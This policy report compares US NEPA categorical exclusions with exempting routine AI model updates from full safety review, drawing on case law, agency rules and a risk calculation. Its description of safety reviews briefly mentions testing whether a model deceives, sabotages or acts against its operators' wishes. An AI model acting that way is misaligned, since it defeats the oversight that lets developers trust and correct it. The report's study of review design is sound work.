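# Categorical exclusions in US environmental review as a model for exempting routine AI model updates from full safety review

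## Environmental review, AI safety review and the case for exempting routine changes

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of an action before they take it. Congress passed it in 1969, and President Nixon signed it on January 1, 1970. Most federal actions get very little study under it, by design. An agency may list the kinds of action that normally have no significant environmental effect, and it prepares no detailed review when it takes an action of a listed kind. Each entry on the list is a categorical exclusion, or "exclusion" for short.

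AI developers have a sorting problem that looks much the same. Before they release a powerful new model, the leading companies test it for serious risks, for instance whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Then they keep changing it. Many of the changes are small, and repeating the whole review for each one would take a great deal of expert time. An exclusion for routine model updates would let a developer ship such changes without a full safety review, provided that someone can tell a routine change from a dangerous one in advance. Federal agencies have been attempting the environmental equivalent since 1978. (NEPA exclusions for building data centers are a different matter, since they concern land, water and power and not the behavior of the models that run inside.)

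### Three levels of environmental review

The Supreme Court has called NEPA a "purely procedural statute", a phrase that the Department of Energy (2025) quoted when it rewrote its own NEPA rules. If an agency expects a new dam to wipe out a fishery, NEPA requires it to publish that prediction but does not prevent it from building the dam, though another law may.

How much an agency has to study depends on how much harm it expects. *Legislative Categorical Exclusions Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes the current statutory levels of review. An action with reasonably foreseeable significant effects needs an environmental impact statement (EIS), the fullest review. If the agency expects no significant effects, or the effects are unknown, it writes a shorter environmental assessment (EA) and moves up to an EIS if it finds significant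 effects. If an exclusion covers the action, the agency writes neither document, but it still checks for extraordinary circumstances, meaning conditions in which a normally excluded action may have significant effects. A road repair beside the last nesting site of a rare bird would likely qualify.

The top and bottom levels of environmental review differ greatly. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert, 2023) mentions a 2020 impact statement for which the agency received and answered about 59,000 public comments. At the bottom level, the SBA Office of Advocacy's notice for small businesses, *White House Issues Guidance on Categorical Exclusions Under NEPA* (2026), lists road repair, pedestrian trail upkeep and equipment upgrades among its examples of excluded work.

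The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a small body in the Executive Office of the President that NEPA created, oversees this system. Using figures from agencies, CEQ estimates that exclusions account for over 95% of all NEPA analyses each year. That figure counts a one-page note on a repaved parking lot the same as a thousand-page study of a mine, and it doesn't measure how often agencies put an action in the wrong class. It does show that the system could not run without exclusions. If agencies had to write even a short assessment for every excluded action, they would be writing at least twenty times as many reviews as they do now.

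An action that qualifies for a categorical exclusion is still subject to NEPA, unlike one that is exempt. It has to fit a published category, and the agency has to apply that category properly. Congress has sometimes exempted actions from NEPA altogether, as it did for certain microchip factories in the Building Chips in America Act of 2023. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Categorical Exclusions Aren't Enough* criticizes policymakers for regularly confusing the two and thinking an excluded project has skipped NEPA. An AI developer with an exemption for minor updates would not have to account for them to anyone, but with an exclusion it would at least have to be able to identify the category and show that the update belonged there.

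The legal basis for categorical exclusions has changed several times, and much of the experience with them comes from rules that no longer exist. NEPA did not mention exclusions when it passed in 1969. CEQ introduced them in 1978 in its first NEPA regulations, which also required each agency to write its own procedures. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank critical of NEPA's reach, reads this as a tacit admission that, after a decade of expansion, every federal action had come to count as "major", including hiring and picnics. On its account, CEQ needed a way to let the trivial ones through. This is an advocate's history, but it does explain why the lists of exclusions contain so many things that nobody would think of as environmental decisions.

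For 45 years exclusions rested on CEQ's regulations. The Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 then added a definition to the statute, under which an exclusion covers a type of action that the agency has found "normally does not significantly affect the quality of the human environment". CEQ withdrew its regulations effective April 11, 2025, so agencies now work from the statute, their own procedures and CEQ guidance that has no legal force. The current guidance, *Establishing, Revising, Adopting, and Applying Categorical Exclusions* (Scarlett, 2026), reports over 2,000 exclusions at more than 80 agencies.

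### Model updates and full safety reviews

A model update is any change to a released AI model or to the way it operates. The lightest kind is an edit to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. An engineer can make one in minutes, and it leaves the model's weights (the numbers set by training) unchanged. Giving the model a new tool, such as a web browser or a place to run code, or letting it compute for longer before it answers also leaves the weights unchanged, but both change what the model can do. Fine-tuning alters the weights by training the model further on a fairly narrow set of examples. A new round of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success, can alter the weights a good deal and add new skills.

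That list runs from least engineering work to most, and there is little reason to think it also ranks the changes by risk. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, has a small example of how poorly the kind of change predicts the effect. The company ran Google's Gemini 4 Neon, without retraining it, at two settings for how much reasoning it does on a problem. The higher setting scored slightly better on the company's overall index but worse on GDP.pdf, one of the tests it used to judge visual reasoning and presentation, with 28.0% against 33.4% at the lower setting. These are capability scores and have no direct bearing on danger, but a rule that exempted all run-time changes as minor would rest on an assumption these results don't support.

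A full safety review is the process of identifying, testing and judging a model's serious risks before release. Practice varies by company, but the main steps are fairly standard. The developer decides which harms to assess, typically help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the model acting against its operators' wishes. It then measures how capable the model is in those areas, trying to draw out its best performance because a weak result may only mean that the test wasn't thorough. Specialists attack the safeguards to see whether a determined user could get around them, and others look for deception or sabotage by the model itself. Someone senior compares the results with thresholds the company set beforehand and decides whether to release the model. The company then writes up its reasons, often for publication. Some developers also bring in outside testers, including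 government institutes.

Parts of a full safety review are automated and easy to repeat. The expert attacks, the trials with human participants and the final judgment are slow, and few people can do them well. Meanwhile, Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks, the fourth of which, Neon, came out on November 18, 2026. Artificial Analysis covered the release of an earlier one, Gemini 4 Argon, on September 30, and Neon has already replaced it in the Gemini app, according to Constantin's *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (2026). Google had also been releasing its cheaper Flash models at a rate of roughly one a month, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026).

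If a full review took four weeks, for example, Google would have had two or three under way at any moment at the autumn's pace of releases. Each would have delayed its model by more than half the time between Argon's release and its replacement. This estimate counts only named releases, not prompt edits, new tools or unannounced rounds of fine-tuning.

Neon also illustrates why a developer would want an exclusion. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented the model as frontier-level intelligence at a lower cost, and independent scores support this. Neon scored one index point above its predecessor, Gemini 4 Carbon, at about 17% less per task. Spending a month of scarce expert time on such a release looks wasteful if the same experts could be studying a model with new abilities. CEQ has long defended exclusions on the ground that they free agencies to concentrate on actions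 with more potential for harm. Reviewers of AI are under strain too; the *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) describes AI's technical progress as faster than many of the frameworks for evaluating and governing it. But the case for an exclusion also depends on the excluded kind of change normally doing no significant harm, and a one-point gain on a general index is very weak evidence of that. An outsider also cannot tell from a version name how much retraining the release involved.

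### Earlier proposals to model AI assessment on NEPA

Using NEPA as a model for governing information technology is an old idea by the field's standards. *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021) gives the fullest account of it. The paper traces the idea back through the privacy impact assessments that Congress required of federal agencies in 2002 and a 2015 proposal by the law professor Michael Froomkin. Froomkin proposed treating mass surveillance as a form of pollution and requiring those responsible to file notices about it. Selbst had also proposed a NEPA-style approach to predictive policing.

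The best-known version is the AI Now Institute's *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), which proposed that public agencies assess any automated decision system, such as software that scores defendants or evaluates teachers, for bias and other harms before using it. The agency would publish the assessment, take comments and give outside researchers access to the system. People who thought the assessment was inadequate could challenge it before an oversight body or in court. Reisman and colleagues explicitly modeled the process on environmental impact statements. They conceded that these statements had by no means solved environmental degradation, but credited them with making agencies more sensitive to environmental values and the public better informed.

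Two parts of that proposal are relevant to exempting routine model updates. First, the definition of a covered system has to be narrow enough that an official who spell-checks meeting notes does not have to assess the spell-checker. In NEPA terms, that is an exemption. Second, agencies would redo their assessments on a schedule, perhaps every two years, but a minimal update of the old document would be enough if there had been no significant change in the system, its setting or the need for outside research. This is closer to an exclusion, because the lighter treatment depends on a finding that nothing important has happened. But it covers systems that have stayed much the same, while an exclusion for model updates would have to cover systems that the developer has deliberately changed, which is harder to justify.

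Selbst groups the proposals by origin. Those based on NEPA use open-ended questions and call for long, public answers. A second group is based on European data protection law, which requires an assessment when processing personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk, but does not require anyone to publish it. Canada's government uses a questionnaire of around 60 questions to score a system and place it in one of four impact levels, with heavier duties at each higher level. Of these, the Canadian scheme looks most like a light screen, a quick set of tests that decides whether a full review is necessary. Mehta and colleagues find its questions subjective and thin on design details, and suspect that it may work mainly as a rubber stamp.

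Selbst also cites Bryan Casey and two co-authors, who observe that under the European rule, showing that a system needs no assessment will often require an assessment. Any exclusion for model updates has the same problem. It saves no work if a fine-tune must be tested as thoroughly as the original model to show that it is harmless. It helps only where a simpler check, such as identifying the type of change or running a few quick tests, reliably predicts what the full review would find.

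Mehta and colleagues argue that impact statements encouraged agencies to evaluate effects piecemeal and ended up justifying projects more than holding anyone to account, and that AI documentation has inherited this fault. A model card, the standard summary developers publish about a model, records performance at one moment. They think such a snapshot explains very little about a product like Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, which combines several interacting models and safety filters and continually receives user feedback. They want continuous records, with a log of every change. Their argument weakens the case for an exclusion in one respect, because if snapshots become outdated quickly, a year-old full review is a poor basis for exempting today's update. But it also supports an exclusion, because a fresh full review of each version would only be another snapshot, and a cheap running log might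 reveal more.

The nearest precedent found in a general web search is the renewal clause of 2018. The search found no published proposal of an exclusion for AI model updates, though one may exist in a preprint or a forum post. The comparison with NEPA exclusions therefore appears to be original to this report.

### Who would classify the change

The two systems differ most in who decides what is exempt. Under NEPA, public agencies decide both which categories of actions are normally harmless and whether a given project falls within one. This holds for private projects too. Selbst notes that NEPA covers any project that needs federal money or a federal permit, so companies have taken part in impact assessment for as long as governments have. A pipeline company may lobby for an exclusion, but it cannot grant itself one. Courts can then review the agency's decisions. According to a legal text,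 *Chapter 7A Categorical Exclusions*, an agency that creates an exclusion without supporting evidence lacks the record required by the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on agency decisions.

An AI developer would be classifying its own product with a launch date approaching and, in most cases, no court to review its decision. The NEPA-based proposals give little help with this, because most of them concern software that public agencies buy or use. Selbst, who does consider the private sector, expects assessments to depend on companies' expertise and to be shaped by their interest in profit and in avoiding liability. He concludes that assessments will improve the design of systems only at firms that already feel some social obligation, but that the documentation can be useful to regulators whatever the firm's motives. If he is right, an exclusion that dropped the record along with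 the review would lose the more dependable benefit. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021), which compares impact assessment across several fields, also warns against defaulting to self-assessment and narrow technical metrics, and a light internal screen could easily amount to that.

In environmental review, agencies do not routinely tell anyone when they apply an existing categorical exclusion, so a misuse may go unnoticed. If somebody does notice it, a court can correct it.

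An environmental impact statement must disclose a project's effects, but the agency may go ahead whatever it finds, whereas a safety review is supposed to be able to stop a release. Wrongly excluding a project deprives the public of information and a chance to object. A developer that wrongly exempts an update may skip the only point at which it would have held the model back. However, an update is easier to reverse than a project such as a dam, because the developer can withdraw it from its own servers within hours. The developer can't recall the model once it has published the weights for anyone to download.

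## How a categorical exclusion is established and applied

Most of a federal agency's work on an exclusion comes when it adds a category of actions, such as repaving existing roads, to its list of exclusions. When someone later proposes to repave a road, the agency checks only that the project fits the category and that nothing about it is unusual. According to Bloomberg Law's *White House Gives Agencies Playbook on Permitting Shortcuts* (2026), an exclusion can cut permitting from several years to a few weeks in the most extreme cases.

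The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) issued guidance on April 9, 2026 that covers both establishing and applying categorical exclusions. In *CEQ Issues Guidance on Categorical Exclusions* (2026), CEQ chairman Katherine Scarlett described the aim as helping agencies find "an off-ramp from unnecessary levels of environmental review".

### Creating the category

The agency first writes a substantiation record, which sets out its evidence that the category is normally harmless. Next it sends the draft exclusion and the record to CEQ for consultation, which typically takes 30 days. It then publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and tells readers where to find the record. NEPA does not require the agency to invite comments, though another law may, and the agency can choose to do so anyway. The Department of Energy's *National Environmental Policy Act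 (NEPA) Implementing Procedures* (2025) commit the department to looking for opportunities to skip the 30-day consultation where it judges that the law allows.

Scarlett asks agencies to write the exclusion in plain language and to state its limits, such as a maximum length in miles or a restriction to previously disturbed land. The amount of evidence should be proportional to the effects the agency can foresee. A category of nearly harmless actions may need only a brief discussion.

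The most common evidence for an exclusion is a set of past environmental assessments. When an assessment concludes that a project will do no significant harm, the agency issues a finding of no significant impact (FONSI). If an agency has assessed 40 culvert replacements and issued a FONSI for each, it can argue that the next one would end the same way. An agency may also rely on another agency's exclusion for similar actions, on published research, or on the judgment of experienced staff and outside experts, provided it explains who they are and how they reached their view. It may also use a past environmental impact statement, but it must then explain why a document written for a project with foreseeable significant effects supports a claim that the excluded actions normally have none.

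Many FONSIs depend on conditions. Suppose an agency found that clearing brush beside a river would do no significant harm because the crew would stay away during the nesting season. That finding is not evidence about the effects of clearing brush during the nesting season. Scarlett therefore advises that an exclusion relying on such a finding should apply only at the same time of year. If the projects that were assessed but did not receive a FONSI share a feature, that feature may also belong in the text of the exclusion as a limit.

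Similarly, an AI developer might have reviewed dozens of fine-tunes that all ran behind a filter blocking dangerous biology questions. Those reviews could support an exclusion for further fine-tunes behind the same filter, but not for fine-tunes where a customer is allowed to turn the filter off.

### A looser test than in 1978

Under CEQ's 1978 regulations, the actions in an excluded category had to have no significant environmental effect "individually or cumulatively", so an agency had to consider the effects of each action alone and of all of them together. Elsewhere the regulations described excluded actions as ones that "normally" need no EA or EIS, which allowed for some exceptions from the start. The definition Congress added in 2023 includes "normally" but not "cumulatively".

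Scarlett interprets "normally" as "considerably more often than not" but gives no percentage. Read literally, this definition might allow a category in which a quarter of the actions do significant harm, since three-quarters is arguably considerably more than half. However, an agency would be unwise to defend such a category in court, and it should catch some of the harmful actions when it checks individual projects.

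The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ)'s earlier guidance, *Final Guidance for Federal Departments and Agencies* (2010), was stricter in several ways. Some of its requirements came from the regulations CEQ has since withdrawn.

| | 2010 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Effects to consider | Individual and cumulative | No mention of cumulative effects |
| Past FONSIs as evidence | Not enough without monitoring or other confirmation | Can be enough, with no duty to gather new data |
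| Public involvement | Notice and an opportunity to comment | Notice only, unless another law requires more |
| Review of existing exclusions | At least every seven years | No set interval |

The change in how agencies may use past FONSIs matters because a FONSI is a forecast, issued before the work begins. If an office uses the same method for forty FONSIs and that method can't detect some kind of harm, all forty will leave it out. In 2010 the Council on Environmental Quality wanted agencies to check the actual effects of past actions. An agency with no experience of a kind of action could first run a few demonstration projects and measure their effects. AI safety reviews that share a test suite have the same weakness as FONSIs that share a method, and the equivalent check would use data on what users managed to do with the model after release.

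The two documents also differ on when an agency should drop an exclusion. In 2010 the Council on Environmental Quality told agencies to delete or narrow an exclusion if the actions it covered threatened significant effects "with some regularity". Scarlett gives three examples of reasons for removal, none of which concerns harm: the agency no longer uses the exclusion, its legal powers have changed, or NEPA no longer covers the action. An agency can still act on evidence of harm, and the Department of Energy has committed to reconsidering an exclusion if it learns of substantial new information about environmental effects.

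### What a substantiation record contains

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal research agency, needed new exclusions after Congress gave its parent department $50 billion in 2022 to support the semiconductor industry. NIST asked for public comment in *National Environmental Policy Act; Proposed Implementing Procedures and Categorical Exclusions* (2024) and issued its final rules as *National Environmental Policy Act Procedures* (2025). NIST's *Record of Substantiation of New National Environmental Policy Act Categorical Exclusions* gives the evidence for 16 exclusions. Because NIST wrote the record under the older rules, it concludes that the actions in each category normally have no significant effect "individually or in the aggregate".

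NIST's 16 categorical exclusions range from buying office furniture to putting up small buildings. A new building qualifies only if it disturbs no more than one acre, on ground that people have already disturbed. NIST has to document each use of half of the exclusions, but normally doesn't document uses of the others, which include routine purchases and mowing lawns.

NIST's exclusion for laboratory research is the closest to what an AI developer would want. It covers new research in an existing laboratory if the safeguards there prevent environmental effects, the work stays within "previously established safety levels", and the use of the facility does not change. It does not cover entirely new types of research that could require major changes to the property and new environmental permits, or demonstrations at a scale meant to show that a technology is ready for commercial use. New work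 can therefore go ahead without its own assessment as long as it stays inside boundaries that somebody has already examined. For a laboratory, many of those boundaries are numbers in an air or water permit. An AI developer would need comparably firm limits on a model's capabilities, which are harder to measure.

NIST's evidence for this exclusion is fairly thin. It based the text on exclusions at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) and the Department of Energy. NTIA had drawn on exclusions at six other federal bodies. The Department of Energy had relied on four environmental assessments (EAs) of nanomaterials facilities, which found no potential for significant harm if the right controls were in place. NIST added two EAs of Department of Energy laboratories, from 2003 and 2007, and a 2011 decision to apply an exclusion at one of those laboratories. NIST's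 summaries of these two EAs give their conclusions but no later measurements.

NIST also notes that the similar exclusions at the two agencies have caused no controversy. This is weak evidence, because agencies rarely tell the public when they use an exclusion.

However, NIST was careful about conditions. The Department of Energy attaches a standard set of conditions to the exclusions that NIST used as models. One requires containment for work with genetically engineered organisms. NIST reproduces them all and explains that it designed its own exclusions and project checks to account for them. Its staff must also verify the safeguards for each research project, and they can't use the exclusion unless they confirm that the safeguards work. These checks partly make up for the thin evidence behind the category, but only if the staff do them properly.

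### *Sierra Club v. Bosworth*: deciding first and gathering evidence afterwards

A court can strike down an exclusion if the agency's record does not support it. The leading example is *Sierra Club v. Bosworth* (2007), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. After a very bad fire season in 2000, the Forest Service created an exclusion for removing brush and trees that could feed a wildfire. For each project, it covered cutting and thinning on up to 1,000 acres and controlled burning on up to 4,500 acres. The exclusion could apply across 192 million acres of national forest and grassland.

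The Forest Service had surveyed about 2,500 earlier projects covering more than 2.5 million acres. But it collected this data after announcing that it intended to create the exclusion, and the official who requested the data wrote that the agency would "put this information to good use supporting a categorical exclusion". The court held that an agency cannot reach its conclusion before looking for evidence to support it.

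It also found the analysis inadequate. The Forest Service conceded that it had not analyzed the cumulative effects of the exclusion as a whole. A report on the survey dismissed erosion and soil damage as local and temporary, but the exclusion did not limit the number of projects in one watershed or how close together they could be. The report listed measures to reduce harm, but the exclusion did not require any of them. The agency also had not adequately addressed strong criticism from state agencies and the US Fish and Wildlife Service.

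Twelve of the surveyed projects, or about 0.5%, had significant effects. The court objected that nobody had identified what was different about those 12, so the Forest Service could not write limits that would keep similar projects out of the exclusion. It did not say that 12 was too many. An AI developer in the same position should probably spend more time on the one fine-tune that made a model more dangerous than on the hundreds that did not.

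The court rejected one of the Sierra Club's arguments, that an agency must prepare an EA or EIS before it creates an exclusion. Andrew Kleinfeld, one of the three judges, thought it was common sense that clearing brush near towns would do more good than harm, but he voted against the Forest Service because its lawyers had pointed to nothing in the record that supported his intuition.

The court ordered an injunction to stop the Forest Service from using the exclusion, by then four years old, until the agency completed an adequate assessment. The injunction did not apply to projects that the agency had approved before the lawsuit began in October 2004.

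The challengers in *Bosworth* would have a harder time winning today. The requirement to analyze cumulative effects came from the 1978 regulations, which no longer exist. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court also told judges to defer substantially to agencies in NEPA cases, a point the Department of Energy emphasizes in its procedures. But the Administrative Procedure Act still requires agencies to connect their evidence to their conclusions, so an agency that decides first and gathers its evidence later probably still risks losing in court.

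### Checking an individual project

Once an exclusion exists, the agency must check that each proposed project fits its terms and then look for extraordinary circumstances. NIST lists 12 of these, including possible effects on endangered species, highly uncertain effects, and effects that become significant in combination with other projects.

Scarlett advises that the "mere presence" of an extraordinary circumstance does not rule out the exclusion unless the agency's own procedures make it disqualifying. For example, the agency can still use the exclusion for a trench planned near an archaeological site if it finds that significant harm is unlikely, or if the builder moves the trench. In either case, the agency should write a concise explanation.

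This position is older than the 2026 guidance. According to the court in *Bosworth*, the Forest Service adopted the same "mere presence" wording in 2002, after judges read its previous rules as requiring fuller review whenever a listed condition was present. In 2010 the Council on Environmental Quality also agreed with commenters that the decision should depend on the likely impact, though it accepted that some agencies had stricter procedures.

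The threshold for harm has changed more. Under the 1978 rules, extraordinary circumstances were those in which a normally excluded action "may have a significant environmental effect". Now the agency asks whether the action is *likely* to have a *reasonably foreseeable* significant adverse effect. An effect that nobody understands may happen, but it is hard to call likely or foreseeable. The new wording could therefore exempt from full review the projects the agency knows least about.

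The Department of Energy closes this gap in its own procedures. Its staff must determine that the proposal fits a listed category, that nobody has split up a larger project to make it fit, and that no extraordinary circumstance is likely to cause significant harm. If they do not know what effect an extraordinary circumstance will have, they cannot use the exclusion. The department posts most of these decisions online, generally within two weeks. It can cover a year of routine maintenance with a single decision if it first considers the combined effects.

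A rule about unknown effects would matter even more for AI. If a fine-tune gave a model an unfamiliar skill, a developer working under the "likely" standard could release the update because it had no evidence of danger. Under the Department of Energy's rule, the developer would first have to find out whether the skill was dangerous. But reviewers are often uncertain about new models, so a strict rule could send a large share of updates to full review. In 2010 the Council on Environmental Quality advised that if an agency needs an extensive list of extraordinary circumstances to make an exclusion safe, it should ask whether the category is suitable for exclusion at all.

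### *City of Los Angeles v. Dickson*: ignoring evidence of a dispute

The check for extraordinary circumstances is useful only if the agency does it in time and takes contrary evidence seriously. In *City of Los Angeles v. Dickson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did neither when it changed three arrival routes at Los Angeles International Airport in May 2018.

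The FAA relied on two documents to show that it had reviewed the changes. Both were dated several months after it published the new routes, so the court held that they could not count as that review. The FAA then argued that one of them at least showed that an exclusion applied. But under the FAA's own procedures, a substantial dispute about an action's environmental effects was an extraordinary circumstance that ruled out an exclusion. The record contained evidence of such a dispute, about how far planes on the original routes had been flying below the minimum altitudes, and the FAA did not address it in the document. The court held that applying the exclusion was arbitrary and capricious, the standard phrase for an agency decision without a rational basis.

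*Dickson* is an unpublished decision that does not bind later courts, and it did little for the cities that won it. The judges left the new routes in place while the FAA redid its review, because the cities had offered nothing to counter the agency's warning that cancelling the routes would be disruptive. The FAA redid the review only after a further court order in 2023, and it again concluded that an exclusion applied, this time one for changes to flight procedures at 3,000 feet or higher.

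Culver City and Malibu challenged that decision too, and lost in March 2026 in the Ninth Circuit's *City of Culver City v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2026). The court dismissed the case because the cities had not shown that the 2018 changes, rather than the original 2016 routes, threatened their interests, so it did not consider whether the second review was adequate. The changes adjusted altitudes and speeds but not the flight paths, the number of flights or the types of plane. Malibu's evidence concerned an increase in flights that dated from 2016, and the deadline for challenging the 2016 routes had long passed. Culver City submitted no evidence of injury.

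Someone harmed by an updated AI model could face a similar problem, because they would have to show that the earlier version would not have caused the same harm. The developer can run both versions side by side, but an outsider often can't, especially after the developer withdraws the earlier one. A developer that exempts an update should therefore keep the earlier version available for testing.

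Federal appeals courts rarely decide cases about exclusions. Hudson's *NEPA Case Law—2021* counts 18 substantive NEPA decisions by these courts that year. Only two concerned exclusions, although exclusions account for nearly all NEPA analyses. One was *Dickson*, and in the other the court upheld an exclusion for work on a highway interchange in Vermont. The low number may mean that agencies usually apply exclusions correctly. It may also mean that few people find out about them, or that few of those who do can both afford to sue and prove an injury.

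### What 60 clean reviews would prove

Suppose an AI developer seeks an exclusion for light fine-tunes, and independent reviewers carry out full safety reviews of 60 of them and find that none materially raises risk. This would be a better record than many agencies have, and it would easily meet the "considerably more often than not" standard. Even 11 clean reviews in a row would show, with 95% confidence, that more than three-quarters of such updates are harmless.

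But 60 clean reviews do not show that the rate of dangerous updates is zero. If a fraction *p* of all light fine-tunes materially raise risk, the chance of drawing 60 harmless ones in a row is (1 − *p*)^60. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the evidence at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

So the true rate could be as high as about 5%. If the developer then exempts 200 updates, as many as about 10 could be ones that mattered. The real number could well be zero, but the developer can't tell from these reviews.

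The calculation also makes some generous assumptions. It treats the 60 updates as a random sample of those the developer will exempt later, which becomes less plausible as models and training methods change. It also assumes that the reviews never miss a dangerous update. If they miss half, the upper limit roughly doubles, to about 19 in 200. However, if a check for extraordinary circumstances caught four out of five dangerous updates, only two of the original 10 would get through.

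More reviews would lower the upper limit only slowly. It takes about 300 clean reviews to bring it down to 1%, and about 3,000 to reach 0.1%. A developer able to complete 3,000 full reviews would have little need for an exclusion. For comparison, the Forest Service's survey in *Bosworth* found significant effects in about 0.5% of projects.

### Frequent small harms and rare catastrophes

Whether 10 bad cases in 200 is acceptable depends on how bad they are. If 5% of small road projects each do $50,000 of damage to a stream, the average damage is $2,500 per project, which may well be less than the cost of writing an EA for each one. The total damage is also fairly predictable, and the agency can often repair a stream. So it makes sense to exempt the whole category and accept some mistakes.

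Now suppose only one model update in 1,000 does serious harm, but the harm comes to $10 billion, perhaps because the update helps someone carry out a biological attack. The average harm is $10 million per update, 4,000 times the average for the road projects. Yet the updates more easily pass a test of what is "normal", because 99.9% of them are harmless, compared with 95% of the road projects, and the test measures only how often significant harm occurs, not how large it is.

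A clean record can be misleading for the same reason, because counting past cases detects frequent harms reasonably well but rare ones very poorly. With a 5% rate of harm, 60 reviews in a row would all be clean only about 5% of the time, but with a rate of one in 1,000, they would all be clean about 94% of the time.

An exclusion adds risk only to the extent that a full safety review would have caught the one dangerous update in 1,000. Catching such updates is the main purpose of the full review, and a developer that doubts its review can do so has a more serious problem than the burden of paperwork.

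A better argument for exempting an update would explain why it *cannot* do serious harm, much as NIST relies on physical containment and permit limits as well as past assessments. A developer might show that an update only changes the formatting of answers and that the model scores far below the level of concern on every dangerous skill. The developer would still need to run tests, but would not need a record of thousands of earlier updates that turned out well.

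## Exclusions based on an earlier assessment, and the Macondo well

Most exclusions describe an activity, such as repaving a road or mowing a lawn. A few instead let an agency skip the assessment of an action if it has already assessed a similar one and found it harmless. An AI developer would probably find this kind of exclusion the most natural to copy. The developer would need only a full safety review of one model and a reason to think that the updated version is much the same, rather than evidence about fine-tunes in general.

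### The Air Force exclusion for similar actions

The US Air Force has an exclusion of this kind, which until 2025 was item A2.3.11 in Appendix B of its NEPA regulation, 32 CFR Part 989. It covers an action that resembles one the Air Force has already found to have an insignificant impact "in a similar setting". That finding must come from an EIS, or from an EA that ended in a FONSI.

Suppose an air base wants to build a hangar. Two years ago, it assessed a hangar of the same size beside the same runway and issued a finding of no significant impact (FONSI). The base can cite that FONSI and skip a new environmental assessment. But if the new site borders a wetland, the setting is no longer similar, and the base can't use the exclusion even if the buildings are identical.

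The exclusion does not define "similar", so a lot depends on the record. Under the old Air Force rule, as reproduced in FindLaw's *§ 32.989.13 Categorical exclusion* (2025), officials at any level could apply an exclusion without writing anything down unless the list of exclusions said otherwise. For similar actions, the list required the base's environmental office to complete AF Form 813 and name the earlier assessment. On this form, the office that wants the project describes it and the alternatives, and environmental staff mark the expected effect on subjects such as noise, air quality and water as positive, adverse, absent or unknown. Anyone who reads the form can look up the earlier assessment and judge whether the two actions are similar. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) also barred local offices from adding or widening exclusions through supplements to the Air Force rule.

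Naming an earlier assessment also prevents a chain of comparisons. A hangar that the base approves under the exclusion gets a form but no EA, so the base can't cite it to justify the next hangar. The base has to cite the hangar it assessed.

Suppose an AI developer lets each update score up to 5% higher than the previous version on a test of some dangerous skill. After 10 updates, the score could be 63% higher (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), although no single increase looked important. If the developer instead compares every update with the reference model, the one that went through full review, the score can't rise more than 5% above that model's without a new review.

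However, the exclusion for similar actions sets no age limit on the earlier assessment, so a base could in principle cite a FONSI from 1985. It also sets no limit on repeated use, whereas the Air Force's exclusion for moving a few aircraft to a base with similar aircraft requires further analysis if a base uses it repeatedly. Another Air Force exclusion covers continuing or resuming an activity that was properly evaluated when it began, but only if site conditions, land uses and surrounding circumstances have not changed. That condition would have been a sensible addition to the exclusion for similar actions.

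The Air Force removed its whole NEPA regulation on July 1, 2025. The Department of the Air Force's *Removal of Environmental Impact Analysis Process (EIAP) Regulation* (2025) explains that the regulation supplemented CEQ rules that no longer existed. The Department of Defense (2025) kept the exclusion by copying it into a department-wide list, with the same wording and the same form. It opened every exclusion on the list to all branches, so the Army can use this one too, although the text still requires an "Air Force approved" document. The Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, kept the exclusion as number A93-11 in the April 2026 version of its procedures. These procedures are no longer part of the Code of Federal Regulations, which makes them quicker to change. The department added guidance on exclusions in September 2026, according to its *National Environmental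 Policy Act* page.

### Determinations of NEPA Adequacy and tiering

The Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the federal land in the western states, has another way to reuse an old review, a Determination of NEPA Adequacy, which concludes that an existing EA or EIS already covers a new proposal. The notice that proposed this procedure, *National Environmental Policy Act Revised Implementing Procedures*, describes it as a way to decide whether the bureau can properly rely on the existing document and to record that the bureau took a "hard look", the courts' phrase for serious attention to environmental effects. The bureau's handbook had staff check whether the new proposal was essentially similar to one in the earlier document, whether the location was comparable, and whether new information had undermined the analysis.

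These questions resemble the Air Force's test, but the bureau is claiming that it has already disclosed the action's effects, not that the action is harmless. If it has published an EIS predicting that a field of gas wells will drive the sage grouse out of a valley, it may be able to use a determination to approve another well in that field. An AI developer that calls an update "the same as last time" could likewise mean either that the update is as harmless as the reference model or that the developer has already examined the risks and accepted them. In the second case the model may be quite dangerous, and the developer is relying on whatever safeguards made the risk acceptable.

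Tiering goes less far than either of these, because the agency still writes a new review but keeps it short by referring to a broader one for the general issues. The Department of Defense (2025) encourages tiering and gives the example of moving from a statement on a program to an analysis of one site. An EIS on a ten-year logging program might explain how forest roads affect rivers, so that the EA for one road can focus on the river it crosses.

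| | Air Force exclusion | Determination of NEPA Adequacy | Tiering |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's claim | The action resembles a harmless one | An existing review covers the action | A broader review covers the general issues |
| Earlier finding | No significant impact | Harmless or harmful | Harmless or harmful |
| New work | A form that names the earlier assessment | A written determination | A shorter EA or EIS |

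The rules on old reviews have changed. On March 26, 2026, the Bureau of Land Management withdrew its 184-page handbook in favor of department-wide procedures (*Rescission of H-1790-1*, 2026). The Department of the Interior, its parent department, had already rescinded about 80% of its NEPA regulations and moved most of them into its own handbook, according to its *National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* page.

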